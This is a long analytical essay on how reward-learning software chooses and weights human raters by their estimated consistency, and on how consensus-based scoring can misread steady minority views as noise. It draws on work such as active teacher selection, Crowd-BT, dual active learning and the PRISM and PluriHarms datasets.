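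How much say Tom has about families and medical decisions therefore depends on whether the comparisons on that topic are close. If they are, he has none, even if he judges many comparisons between good medical advice and nonsense. A designer can detect this by sorting the questions by the estimated gap between the two answers before counting how many each rater received.

Whether Tom has lost anything he was owed depends on the raters' role. If the developer wants evidence, it loses almost nothing by asking someone more consistent, because Tom picks the better answer only 52 percent of the time on a comparison with a gap of 0.2. His complaint is still valid if raters hold authority.

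Developers can also try to make Tom more consistent by making comparisons easier, which selecting raters does not do. Xing points out that a comparison can be hard because the answers are nearly equal in value, or because a hurried reader misses a large difference between them, such as a dangerous omission in fluent medical advice. In both cases raters split almost evenly, and a standard reward model records a small gap. More time, clearer instructions or a tool that highlights the differences might double a rater's β, which would quadruple the information in each judgment on a close comparison.

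### Learning from mistakes

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) argues for asking less consistent raters. In its example, two raters compare A with B, and A is slightly better. One rater always picks A, so the software learns that A is better but not by how much. The other sometimes mixes up answers of similar value, so occasional choices of B show that the gap is small. If the software knows that a rater's β is 1, it can infer a gap of about 0.2 when the rater picks A 55 percent of the time, and about 3 when the rater picks A 95 percent of the time.

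This is consistent with the table, where the steadiest rater gives the most information about a small gap. Unlike the raters in the table, the steady rater in the example makes no mistakes at all. Such a person's choice is predictable even when the gap is tiny, because predictability depends on the product of β and the gap.

They tested the idea on a simulated restaurant recommender. Each restaurant had cleanliness and spiciness scores from 1 to 10 and a label for whether it was vegan-friendly. The software had to learn a weight between −10 and 10 for each feature from the answers of 21 simulated raters. It was given the raters' β values, which were evenly spaced from 0 to 4. At each of 100 steps, it received a random pair of restaurants, calculated the expected error in its weight estimates after each rater's answer, and sent the pair to the rater whose answer would leave the lowest expected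 error. The researchers repeated this 100 times with new weights.

They tried two measures of error, squared distance from the true weights and log loss. Log loss penalizes the software for giving the true weights a low probability, and minimizing its expected value amounts to maximizing information gain. With either measure, the method did better than always asking the most consistent rater, always asking a rater with β = 1, or choosing raters at random.

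The best β fell as learning went on. At first the software's estimate did not show which of two restaurants was better, and answers from consistent raters settled that quickly. Later the estimate usually showed which was better, but working out how much better required answers from raters who made mistakes. When the estimate was narrow and clearly on one side of zero, the most informative rater had a β of about 1.

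Asking the most consistent rater is still much better than choosing one at random. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, trained simulated machines on feedback from four artificial raters, each an expert on a different part of the task. Choosing the most consistent rater for each question raised the average final score from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on balancing a pole. They ran each version only five times, and the balancing scores varied widely. They also gave the software each rater's true β for each question, which they acknowledge would be unknown for real people.

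The restaurant simulation favors inconsistent raters more than most feedback projects would, because two competent chatbot answers are seldom as far apart as its restaurants. If cleanliness has a weight of 5 and two restaurants differ by 4 points on it, that feature alone creates a gap of 20. The formula then gives an ideal β of 0.12, lower than the β of every simulated rater except the one who chose at random. Most random pairs were lopsided for nearly everyone in the pool.

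The falling β also partly reflects the random choice of questions. For computerized exams that adapt to the candidate, specialists have recommended the opposite order. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) describes a method that uses less discriminating questions early, while the estimate of the candidate's ability is rough, and saves the most discriminating ones for the end. An examiner can match each question's difficulty to the candidate, so discriminating questions become more useful as the estimate improves. Software that picks comparisons as well as raters could likewise keep finding close calls, and would then still need the steadiest raters. The exam method also evens out how often each question gets used, which a feedback designer might want to copy.

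### When mistakes reveal less

The argument for learning from mistakes works only if raters make more of them when the gap is small. Some errors, such as misclicks or always choosing whatever appears first, don't depend on the gap. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) sets out a rival model in which each rater reverses a fixed share of their answers regardless of the gap. If a rater with β = 1 reverses one answer in five at random, the information in each answer at a gap of 3 drops from 0.045 to 0.004. Tom's choices often change when the answers swap places on the screen, so he may be this kind of rater. If so, he is not much use for lopsided comparisons either.

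Some evidence suggests that real raters agree more when the gap is larger. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several people judged the same comparison and said how strongly they felt. The researchers held back one annotator's judgment. When the other annotators all favored the same answer, the held-back annotator was more likely to agree with them if their judgments were stronger. However, the test could not separate a large gap from low noise, and it left out comparisons on which the other annotators disagreed.

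The software also needs a value for β. Suppose a rater picks A three times out of four. Either a β of 1 and a gap of 1.1 or a β of 4 and a gap of 0.27 would produce that result. More answers from the same rater to the same comparison would give a more precise estimate of the product of β and the gap, but Xing proves that they can't determine either number separately. The software needs outside information about the rater or the scores before it can use the rater's mistakes to measure the gap.

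Errors in β do different harm depending on whether the software is interpreting answers or choosing whom to ask. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that overestimating β harms learning more than underestimating it, because the software becomes too confident in mistaken answers. They advise guessing low when in doubt. That is sensible for interpreting answers, but it can make a person less likely to be asked, because halving their estimated β cuts the apparent value of their answer on a close call to a quarter.

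Their own experiments support this. In one, the software could request different kinds of feedback, and the simulated person's comparisons had a β of 10. When the software assumed a β of 1 for every kind of feedback, it requested the wrong kinds and learned less. In a study with seven people, fitting β to each kind of feedback helped most when the software chose which kind to request.

Developers can ask raters directly how large the gap between two answers is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), raters stated how much they would pay to get the better answer, which took them roughly 6 to 10 percent longer per comparison. Models trained on these figures had 56 percent less squared error than models trained only on which answer raters preferred. The figures also weren't distributed as Bradley–Terry assumes, which is another reason not to infer gap sizes from raters' mistakes. A developer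 who collects such figures has less need of inconsistent raters, so Tom could lose the lopsided comparisons too.

### Adding prices and timing

The method from the restaurant simulation looks only one answer ahead and assumes that asking has no downside. Freedman and colleagues remove both limits with a framework they call the hidden utility bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and sees each payoff afterward, but here the payoffs stay hidden. In their smallest example, a machine collects an apple worth 8 and then a banana worth 2 without learning either value. It gives up its third turn to ask an expert which fruit is better, and collects apples from then on.

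The Active Teacher Selection algorithm keeps a probability for each possible set of hidden values. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures for every available action, including asking each rater. It subtracts the raters' fees, gives less weight to later rewards and takes the action with the best average result. It may therefore stop asking raters for a while and resume later, whereas most developers collect a fixed batch of feedback before they train.

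The table shows roughly how price trades off against consistency. On a close call with a gap of 0.2, the steadiest rater is worth up to 55 times Tom's fee. At a gap of 1, the steadiest rater is worth about five times his fee, and at a gap of 3, Tom is the better buy at any realistic price. Low fees can make inconsistent raters worth using, except on the closest comparisons.

In the main experiment, the software recommends conferences to a student who finds some types of research paper more relevant than others. Each day it either recommends one of three conferences or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper. The professors' β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. One conference is better if application papers are worth 8 to the student and another is better if they are worth 6, so the size of the gap between types of paper matters as well as their order. The professor with a β of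 50 never errs, so their answers reveal the order but not whether application papers are worth 8 or 6.

Across 20 versions of the task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, Active Teacher Selection earned the highest total reward and learned the papers' values most accurately. The alternatives included schedules that gathered feedback for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped. A version that was given a random professor instead of choosing one usually failed to identify the best conference.

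These results are weaker evidence for learning from mistakes than they may appear. With a gap of 6, the middle professor picks the better type of paper 51.5 percent of the time. By the information formula, it would take about 10,000 of that professor's answers, ten times as many as a run contains, to bring the standard error of the gap down to 2. Most of the benefit of choosing a professor probably came from avoiding the two who answered more or less at random. The fixed schedules were also a weak comparison, because the researchers always used the middle professor for them.

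In separate runs, the software asked fewer questions as the fee for answers rose. It also took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less overall.

For their second application, Freedman and colleagues replaced the raters with COVID-19 tests in a simulated vaccine trial. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a laboratory PCR test $62, and the more expensive tests were more accurate. Active Teacher Selection identified the best vaccine with few tests. Vaccinating people at random without testing scored slightly higher during the trial because it spent nothing on tests, but it did not identify the best vaccine.

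### One set of scores for everyone

These methods treat raters like the diagnostic tests in the vaccine trial. If an antigen test and a PCR test disagree about a patient, at least one is wrong, because the patient either has the virus or does not. The methods likewise treat disagreement between people as a result of noise, differences in expertise or the context in which someone judged.

Freedman and colleagues write that combining different people's values is an open problem in social choice theory and beyond the scope of their work. Freedman (2026) addresses differing values in a separate paper, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, by modeling each rater's preferences. Barnett and colleagues leave differences in taste to future research, even though their own example has people comparing restaurants by how spicy the food is.

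Where the assumption holds, leaving someone out does not bias the result. Given enough answers, Tom and the steadiest rater would lead to the same scores, so the choice between them affects only how many answers are needed. The assumption roughly holds for drug doses, but not for family involvement.

Xing offers some evidence on how well a single set of scores fits real votes, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Under a single set of scores, the odds must multiply, so if people prefer chatbot A to B at two to one, and B to C at two to one, they must prefer A to C at four to one. In 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots, 4.2 percent of the variation in the odds broke this pattern, compared with 2.5 percent expected from chance. The departure is real but small, and Xing notes that pooling different people and topics could have caused it. Even a good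 fit to pooled votes is weak evidence about individuals, because a view held by one voter in ten would hardly change the totals.

Freedman and colleagues warn that β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background. If the estimates of β are biased, the software may ask some groups too rarely and miss important perspectives. They suggest auditing the estimates for demographic bias and adding fairness constraints to how the software allocates questions.

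Accurate estimates of consistency would not solve the problem for Noor. Suppose the software correctly estimates that she is as steady as the best rater in the pool, with a β of 4, and has to determine whether the gap between two answers about family involvement is +0.5 or −0.5. It will readily ask her, because the choice is close. If she picks B, the odds in favor of B rise more than sevenfold, and Tom would have to give eight such answers to shift them as much. But the software treats her answer as evidence of what everybody wants, so if most raters then choose A, it has to count some of the answers as mistakes.

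## How a consistent minority comes to look unreliable

The last example assumed that Noor's β was 4. A real project has to estimate each rater's consistency from the answers, usually without knowing which answers are right. Most methods therefore compare raters with one another. A rater who steadily holds a minority view can then get a low score, just as a careless rater can, because both disagree with the other raters.

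### Scoring raters without an answer key

The simplest way to score raters' reliability is to take the most common answer to each question as correct and count how often each rater gave it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe majority voting as a common way to settle disagreement, in which the developer treats the winning label as the truth and discards the rest. High agreement doesn't guarantee a sensible result. They retell the story of researchers who pursued agreement in rating television violence and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series.

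*CROWDLAB* (2022) scores annotators partly by how often they agree with the consensus and partly by the probability a trained classifier assigns to their labels. If two annotators agree with the consensus equally often, it gives a higher score to the one whose disagreements fall on more doubtful items. This helps an annotator who consistently holds a minority view, unless the classifier has learned the majority's view.

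In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that goes further and weights the votes. It can start from the majority's answers and use them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then recounts the votes, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle. In the simplest version, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1−p)), which is 2.20 for someone who is right 90 percent of the time and zero for someone who is right half the time.

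Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, applied the idea to comparisons. Their method, Crowd-BT, extends the Bradley–Terry model with a probability that each rater agrees with the true preference. It alternates between fitting the items' scores and the raters' probabilities, and it chooses the next comparison and rater together. Crowd-BT reached 90 percent of the best accuracy for 3 percent of the full labeling cost.

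Software can estimate a reward function and each rater's β jointly in the same way. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) also predict consistency from information about the rater, such as age or gender. They aim to fit a single reward model that holds for everyone. If older people prefer different answers, such a model can only represent the difference as lower consistency among older people. A social group would then receive a low score, which is closer to Fricker's testimonial injustice than a mistake about one person would be.

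Much of this research assumes that each item has a single true answer. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) compares about 60 active-learning strategies, and its formal description gives every item one true class. That assumption suits its example, in which engineers judge how much solar power a local electricity grid can take.

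### A minority that is just as consistent

Suppose 80 percent of a rater pool share one set of views and 20 percent share another. The two groups agree on 70 percent of questions and hold opposite views on the other 30 percent. Everyone reports their own view 90 percent of the time, so the groups are equally consistent.

On the disputed questions, the majority's view still gets 74 percent of the answers. Software that looks for one set of preferences therefore learns the majority's view on every question, and then scores raters against it. Majority raters match it 90 percent of the time. Minority raters match it 90 percent of the time on shared questions, but only 10 percent of the time on disputed ones, when they slip:

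0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

If every comparison has a gap of 1, the software estimates the consistency parameter β as ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for majority raters and ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66 for minority raters. It therefore counts the minority raters' different opinions as lower consistency.

A minority rater's answer now looks about 11 times less informative than a majority rater's under the information formula on a close call, and 4.4 times less informative at a gap of 1. It looks more informative only when the gap exceeds about 1.9. Minority raters may therefore still receive lopsided comparisons, which have little effect on what the chatbot says.

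Dawid and Skene's method would give the two groups weights of 2.20 and 0.66, so one majority rater outweighs three minority raters. Suppose three minority raters and two majority raters answer a disputed question, and all five report their own view. The minority's answer wins a simple count three to two, but under the weighted count the majority's answer is estimated to be 11 times as likely to be correct as the minority's.

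Liu and colleagues' dual active learning method uses a separate β for each topic, which protects minority raters on topics where everyone agrees but hurts them on topics where their views differ. If half the questions on a topic are disputed, minority raters match the model half the time, as they would by tossing a coin. Their estimated β is then zero, so by the software's estimate, asking them about that topic would yield no information.

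The problem comes from measuring everyone against one consensus. Comparing raters in pairs instead shows that two minority raters agree 82 percent of the time, just like two majority raters, while a mixed pair agrees only 63 percent of the time. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) uses pairwise agreement to sort annotators into clusters. This could show that Noor belongs to a coherent group, but not Ilse, who doesn't belong to one.

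Choosing test questions more carefully also helps. Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer without expert answers could use comparisons judged by more than ten raters, at least 90 percent of whom agree. In the example, with eleven raters per comparison, only about a tenth of the test questions would be disputed, and minority raters would score 82 percent on the test instead of 66 percent. The filter helps smaller minorities less. If the minority made up only 5 percent of the pool, more disputed questions would pass the filter and its members would score about 70 percent.

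### How selection lowers the scores further

A score of 66 percent assumes that the model has fully learned the majority's view. The model has not yet done so early in a project, while the software asks everyone equally often. Minority raters supply 20 percent of the answers at that stage, so the answers split 74–26 on disputed questions and 90–10 on shared ones. The model is therefore less confident about the disputed questions and penalizes minority raters less for their answers to them.

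Even so, a majority rater's answer on a close call already looks 3.7 times as informative as a minority rater's, so the software selects majority raters more often. Once minority raters supply only 5 percent of the answers, the model's data on disputed questions splits 86–14, and its confidence in the majority's view rises. The minority's usual answers then look like worse mistakes, which lowers those raters' scores and makes the software even less likely to select them.

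| Minority raters' share of answers | Split on disputed questions | Majority rater's apparent advantage on a close call, if scores are fitted first | The same advantage, if scores and β are fitted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74–26 | 3.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 5% | 86–14 | 7.5 times | 9.5 times |
| 0% | 90–10 | 11 times | 11 times |

Joint fitting starts with a larger advantage because it discounts minority answers while it is still learning the scores. The groups' true consistency is the same in every row.

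This loop can occur only if the software updates its estimates of raters' consistency while it collects answers, as Crowd-BT does. Crowd-BT also tests raters on some comparisons whose answers it already estimates to be nearly certain. If these include a disputed question, a minority rater who answers it sincerely fails the test, so the test doesn't help them regain a high consistency estimate.

Dual active learning avoids the loop because Liu and colleagues estimate every β in advance and then keep it fixed. A low initial estimate still puts minority raters at a disadvantage, but it does not fall further. They suggest that future research update the rater model and the reward function together, which would create the loop unless minority views had some protection.

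### A rater who usually disagrees

Suppose that, on questions about how much advice a chatbot should give, most people prefer the answer with more advice and Ilse nearly always picks the one with less. If she agrees with the majority 10 percent of the time and the gap is 1, the formula gives her a β of ln(0.10/0.90), or −2.20.

Liu and colleagues define β as zero or more, so the best available estimate for Ilse is zero and her answers appear to carry no information. The software never asks her about advice, even though her choices on the subject are as predictable as anyone's.

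If β can be negative, the software instead asks Ilse often. Information depends on β squared, so the minus sign disappears and she looks exactly as informative as a majority rater. But the software counts each of her choices as evidence for the answer she rejected. If the gap in favor of the fuller answer could be either +1 or −1, each time she picks the barer answer, the odds in favor of the fuller one rise ninefold.

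In Crowd-BT, a rater who agrees with the true preference half the time counts as a spammer, and their answers drop out of the calculation. Chen and colleagues call a rater who almost never agrees malicious or poorly informed. Crowd-BT is designed to reverse that rater's answers, so a choice of B counts as a reliable rater's choice of A. Liu, Lu and Sun also allow negative values, which they interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behavior.

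Reversing a rater's answers is reasonable when the task is to judge which of two texts is harder to read, since the rater may have misunderstood the instructions. Ilse understood them, and reversing her answers pushes the chatbot toward the advice she dislikes. A developer who counted only how many questions she received would still conclude that the project had included her.

The answers alone can't establish whether Ilse or the majority has things backwards. If the software reversed the sign of every gap and every β, it would predict the same choices but describe the majority as adversarial. Ruling this out requires an outside assumption. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with every rater marked as perfect, reasoning that most raters are good. That is a sensible assumption for questions of fact, but for questions of taste it amounts to deciding that the majority's preference is the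 true one.

### How dual active learning chooses a question and a rater

Dual active learning shows exactly where an estimated β enters the selection. Write z for the difference between two answers' features, such as their length or caution, and H for the information matrix built up from earlier answers. If a rater with consistency β judges the comparison, the determinant of the new matrix is:

det(H + β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ) = det(H) × [1 + β²p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z]

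Since det(H) is the same for every candidate, the software only has to find the comparison and rater with the largest value of β²p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z. The first factor, β²p(1 − p), is the amount of information one answer gives about the gap. The second, zᵀH⁻¹z, measures how uncertain the software still is about that gap.

The rater affects only the first part, and only through β. If the software has little information about family involvement in medical decisions, the second part is large and it asks more questions about families. But that uncertainty doesn't make it more likely to ask Noor. It sends the questions to whichever rater has the most useful β, and hers is poor if the model treats her opinion as inconsistency.

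Theorem 1 of the paper, that the most consistent rater is not always the most informative, follows directly from the first part. Liu and colleagues take it as encouragement to include people from other fields, and suggest that non-lawyers could have useful insights when comparing legal answers.

The theorem shows only that a less consistent rater can sometimes give a better measurement of preferences that everyone shares. A non-lawyer might value plain language over completeness, but the model can't represent that as a separate preference and would just estimate a lower β for that rater.

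The paper's second theorem shows that, as answers accumulate, the method approaches the D-optimal design. This is an advantage over methods that choose only questions or only raters. But the reward parameters describe one set of preferences, so the guarantee doesn't cover how well the model serves people with different preferences.

### The PRISM experiment

To test on PRISM, Liu and colleagues built 42,306 comparisons from the first turn of each conversation, counting the answer with the higher human score as preferred. They sorted the questions into 22 topics and used four-fifths of the comparisons for training. Before selecting anything, they jointly estimated one reward function shared by everyone and a separate β for each of the 14 rater groups on each topic.

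That makes 308 values of β, each based on an average of 137 comparisons. Because everyone in a group shares the same β, Noor's own answers would barely affect her score. If people with her view were spread evenly across the 14 groups, all the groups would look equally consistent and the selection would not disfavor her. The mechanism works only if opinions divide at least roughly along group lines.

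The software also needs a fixed scale, because doubling every gap and halving every β would leave all its predictions unchanged. Liu and colleagues set β to 1 on the first topic for all 14 groups, although setting it for one group would in principle have been enough. This choice assumes that every group is equally consistent on that topic and that none holds the opposite view. No group can therefore look less informative than another on the first topic, whatever its members think. On the other 21 topics, a group with unusual preferences can still get a low β.

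They used a different constraint in a separate experiment with three language models as raters. Each model's β values across five topics had to add up to 10, so every rater had the same average consistency, and a low value on one topic meant higher values elsewhere. A designer could use this rule to prevent anyone from getting a low score on every topic. But it would protect Tom as well as Noor, and the software could still avoid Noor on questions about families.

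Joint selection beat random selection by only 1 point in batches of 50 and half a point in batches of 100. Selecting only the raters beat random selection by 0.6 points in batches of 50 but did slightly worse than random in batches of 100. Joint selection's advantage over random selection was much larger on some outside tests. On an easy set of comparisons from AlpacaEval, a public benchmark, it picked the preferred answer 91 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for random selection.

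Averages like these can't show which users gained. Suppose selection improved the answers by 2 points for four-fifths of users and worsened them by 3 points for the rest. The average would still rise by 1 point, the same as the gain in batches of 50. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports which of the 14 groups the software queried, or how accurate the reward model was for each group.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with wrong estimates of β. In a simulation with true values between 0 and 2, they added random errors of up to 1, 2 or 3, and the method remained stable. But all the errors were upward, as they acknowledge, and unrelated to anyone's opinions. For a consistent minority, the errors would be downward and would affect the whole group at once.

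### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to measure whom selection by information gain leaves out. The mechanism described here is derived from the formulas, and the size of its effect in practice is unknown. The closest evidence concerns how software scores raters and predicts their answers, not how it chooses whom to ask.

The closest test is a simulation in *NUTMEG* by Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025). They created 150 simulated annotators, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority group, and gave each its own rate of careless answers. Each of 500 items received five labels. They varied how many items the groups disagreed about and how careless the annotators were.

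Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods recovered the majority's labels accurately, but they missed more of the minority's labels as the number of disputed items grew. Ivey and colleagues say they expected this result, which was almost inevitable because each method produces only one label per item.

Their stronger evidence is that ignoring group differences made reliability scores considerably less accurate. MACE, a method that assumes annotators either give the one correct label or answer without regard to it, produced scores that correlated at 0.58 with annotators' true reliability. Their own method, NUTMEG, allows each group to have its own correct label, and its scores correlated at 0.81.

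The correlations did not differ significantly between the majority and the minority, but this comparison can't show whether MACE gave minority annotators lower scores on average. Lowering every minority annotator's score by the same amount would leave the correlation within that group unchanged. Lower average scores would still matter if software used them to choose among annotators.

NUTMEG also needs enough answers from each group. In another simulation, it reached 92 percent accuracy on the minority's labels with five answers per item when the minority made up 30 percent of annotators, but it needed more than fifteen when the minority made up 10 percent. A selection rule that asks minority raters less often collects fewer of the answers that would reveal a shared view.

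With real annotators, the benefit of modeling groups depended on the task. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education. NUTMEG's labels improved predictions of politeness, but the methods did not differ significantly on offensiveness. The researchers think opinions about offensiveness in that dataset did not divide by demographic group. Where that is true, scores based on consensus would hurt scattered individuals like Ilse more than any recognizable group.

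*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that even models built to represent different perspectives made larger errors on annotators who disagreed more with others in the same dataset. The researchers had expected the amount of data from each annotator to matter, but found no significant effect, so asking Noor more questions might not be enough to make her predictable. The study measured disagreement with other people, which both Noor and Tom would show, so its results don't show how much of the extra error came from unusual opinions and how much from unstable answers.

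## Telling unstable answers from unusual ones

Noor and Tom both disagree with other raters, but only Tom also contradicts his own answers. A developer can tell them apart by asking each person some questions twice and comparing the two sets of answers with each other rather than with other raters' answers. This way, raters aren't penalized for holding unpopular views.

### Comparing a rater with herself

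In the pool described earlier, minority raters scored only 66 percent against the majority's answers, although everyone reported their own view 90 percent of the time. If the developer asked everyone the same questions twice, raters in either group would repeat their answers 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), either by reporting their view both times or by slipping both times. Ilse, who belongs to no group, would also score 82 percent if she were equally careful. If Tom chooses at random, he would score 50 percent.

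*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether raters' answers reflect real preferences, recommends 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other questions in between so that people don't just remember what they chose. If a developer uses 20 repeats and requires at least 14 matching answers, about 5 percent of steady raters would fail, and about 6 percent of people choosing at random would pass.

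They estimate that repeating 5 percent of the questions adds $250 to a $5,000 project. But a percentage gives too few repeats to raters the software seldom asks, because a rater has to answer 300 questions to get 15 repeats. If the software has already given Noor a low score, she may never get enough repeats to correct it. Giving each person a fixed number of repeats avoids this.

The developer should also swap the order of the two answers when repeating a question. A rater who always picks the first answer will seem perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but will contradict every earlier choice if it changes. The developer should reword some of the repeated questions as well, without changing their meaning. "Is this response helpful?" can become "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy makes it a different question.

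The repeated questions need to include easy ones as well as hard ones. A rater with β = 1 repeats a choice 91 percent of the time when the reward gap is 3 but only 51 percent of the time when it is 0.2. If every repeated question is a close call, nearly every rater will look as inconsistent as Tom.

Few researchers run these checks. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported whether annotators repeated their own answers. The existing results vary widely. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of AI responses overall, in meaning and in form. When the same pairs came back after a delay in reverse order, the ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

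People choosing the answer they would rather receive were less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers to their own questions. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68 percent). The rate was 74 percent where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 percent where they had first called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons, chance could explain the difference.

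People who report their usual preference between two answers 80 percent of the time would agree with themselves 68 percent of the time when asked again. Two such people with identical tastes would also agree with each other only 68 percent of the time. Low agreement, such as the 63 percent between Anthropic's raters and researchers in 2022, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people want different things.

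### Why the same person gives different answers

Survey researchers have studied unstable answers since the 1960s. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave barely related answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Converse concluded that these people had no opinion to report. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and even well-informed people do so on questions they have never considered.

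Other unstable answers come from people who do care about the question but work out a view only when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. People build a judgment from whatever considerations come to mind, so a change of wording can change the result. For example, people choose differently when they hear of a 90 percent survival rate than when they hear of a 10 percent death rate. If Tom thinks of his mother's illness on Monday and his own independence on Thursday, he may sincerely choose B and then A.

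A third possibility is that raters understand the question differently. One person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, so asking again won't reveal the difference.

| Source of the answer | How it shows | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Changes for no apparent reason | Repeat the question |
| Constructed preference | Changes with the wording or with what comes to mind | Reword the question |
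| Habit of picking by position | Changes when the answers swap places | Vary the order |
| Different reading of the question | Stays the same | Interview raters, or compare how groups answer related questions |
| Settled preference | Stays the same | None of these tests should change it |

These tests can show that Noor isn't answering carelessly, but they can't show whether she wants something different from the majority or interprets "helpful" differently. The developer needs a way to represent her preference in the first case and a clearer question in the second.

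Repeating a question doesn't reliably separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences on its own, because both produce answers that change. Researchers also have to judge whether the question gave anyone a reason to care.

### How many answers were unstable

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 out of 673 in *PluriHarms* (36 percent).

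Both figures overstate the instability, because the search matched prompts but people in PRISM scored the responses. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, and in the other 71 the rater may have liked one response better.

The researchers used a lower similarity threshold for PluriHarms, 0.7 instead of 0.9, because no one there rated the same prompt twice. This produced only seven pairs of prompts, and they judged that four of these differed in substance. In one pair about animal cruelty, one request was more graphic than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences came from raters who scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, which the researchers later count as consistent.

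The three pairs with equivalent requests are a fairer test, and 47 of their 281 pairs of ratings (17 percent) differed by more than 30 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. That looks like a constructed preference, but raters as a whole also scored one version 15 points higher than the other, so some of them may have seen a real difference in the wording.

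### What the 44 repeated cases can show

For a closer look, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified each case by reading it:

| Classification | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
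| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% | A response that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These percentages don't describe raters' answers in general, because the sample included only inconsistent ones. Even among inconsistent answers, the share of non-attitudes could range from about 42 to 71 percent, because the sample had only 44 cases.

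The classification also depended on what the researchers thought people could care about. They called all 18 cases with generic content non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. But someone might dislike a chatbot's cheerful manner, as Ilse would.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports much smaller differences when a participant scored identical responses to an opening prompt. The median difference was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. By coincidence there were 44 of these cases too, but they were different ones, usually where two models had produced the same text. Most of these participants saw both copies at once, so the figures show how precisely people place a slider but are weak evidence of whether their views last.

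Many of the 44 inconsistent cases probably have the same weakness. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses from one model side by side, which is the most likely way for a person to score identical text from the same model. Those scores would come from one occasion, not the separate occasions Ghafouri and colleagues describe. Kirk and colleagues report a spike in scores at exactly 50, from people who didn't move the slider. Several of the published examples include a 50, such as scores of 100 and 50 for the same polite reply to a thank-you. A rater who scored one copy and ignored the other would produce that result without changing their mind.

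### What filtering on consistency removes

Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio and split the raters at the median. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Across all raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. If that is right, a developer who keeps only consistent raters would get a stricter AI system.

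The ratio is the variance of a person's ratings of at least five requests on one theme, such as child safety, divided by the variance expected in random groups of the same person's ratings. It doesn't use repeated questions. A low ratio is supposed to indicate a stable preference.

But requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues built this variation into the dataset by generating eleven versions of each starting request, from benign to plainly harmful, and selecting from them. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild requests from severe ones will give widely spread ratings and look inconsistent.

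Strict raters also have less room to vary, because many of their ratings are already near 100. Suppose two people rank five requests in the same order and would each repeat their own scores exactly next week. The strict one gives 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, a variance of 20. The lenient one gives 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, a variance of 250. If random groups of ratings have a variance of 900 for both, their ratios are 0.02 and 0.28. The strict rater looks far more consistent, even though both are equally consistent.

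The analysis in the appendix partly controls for this by dividing by each person's own baseline. This corrects for people who use only a small part of the scale on every theme, but not for a theme on which most of a strict rater's scores bunch at the top, as in the example. The ceiling could therefore explain some of the correlation, and the paper doesn't report enough to show how much.

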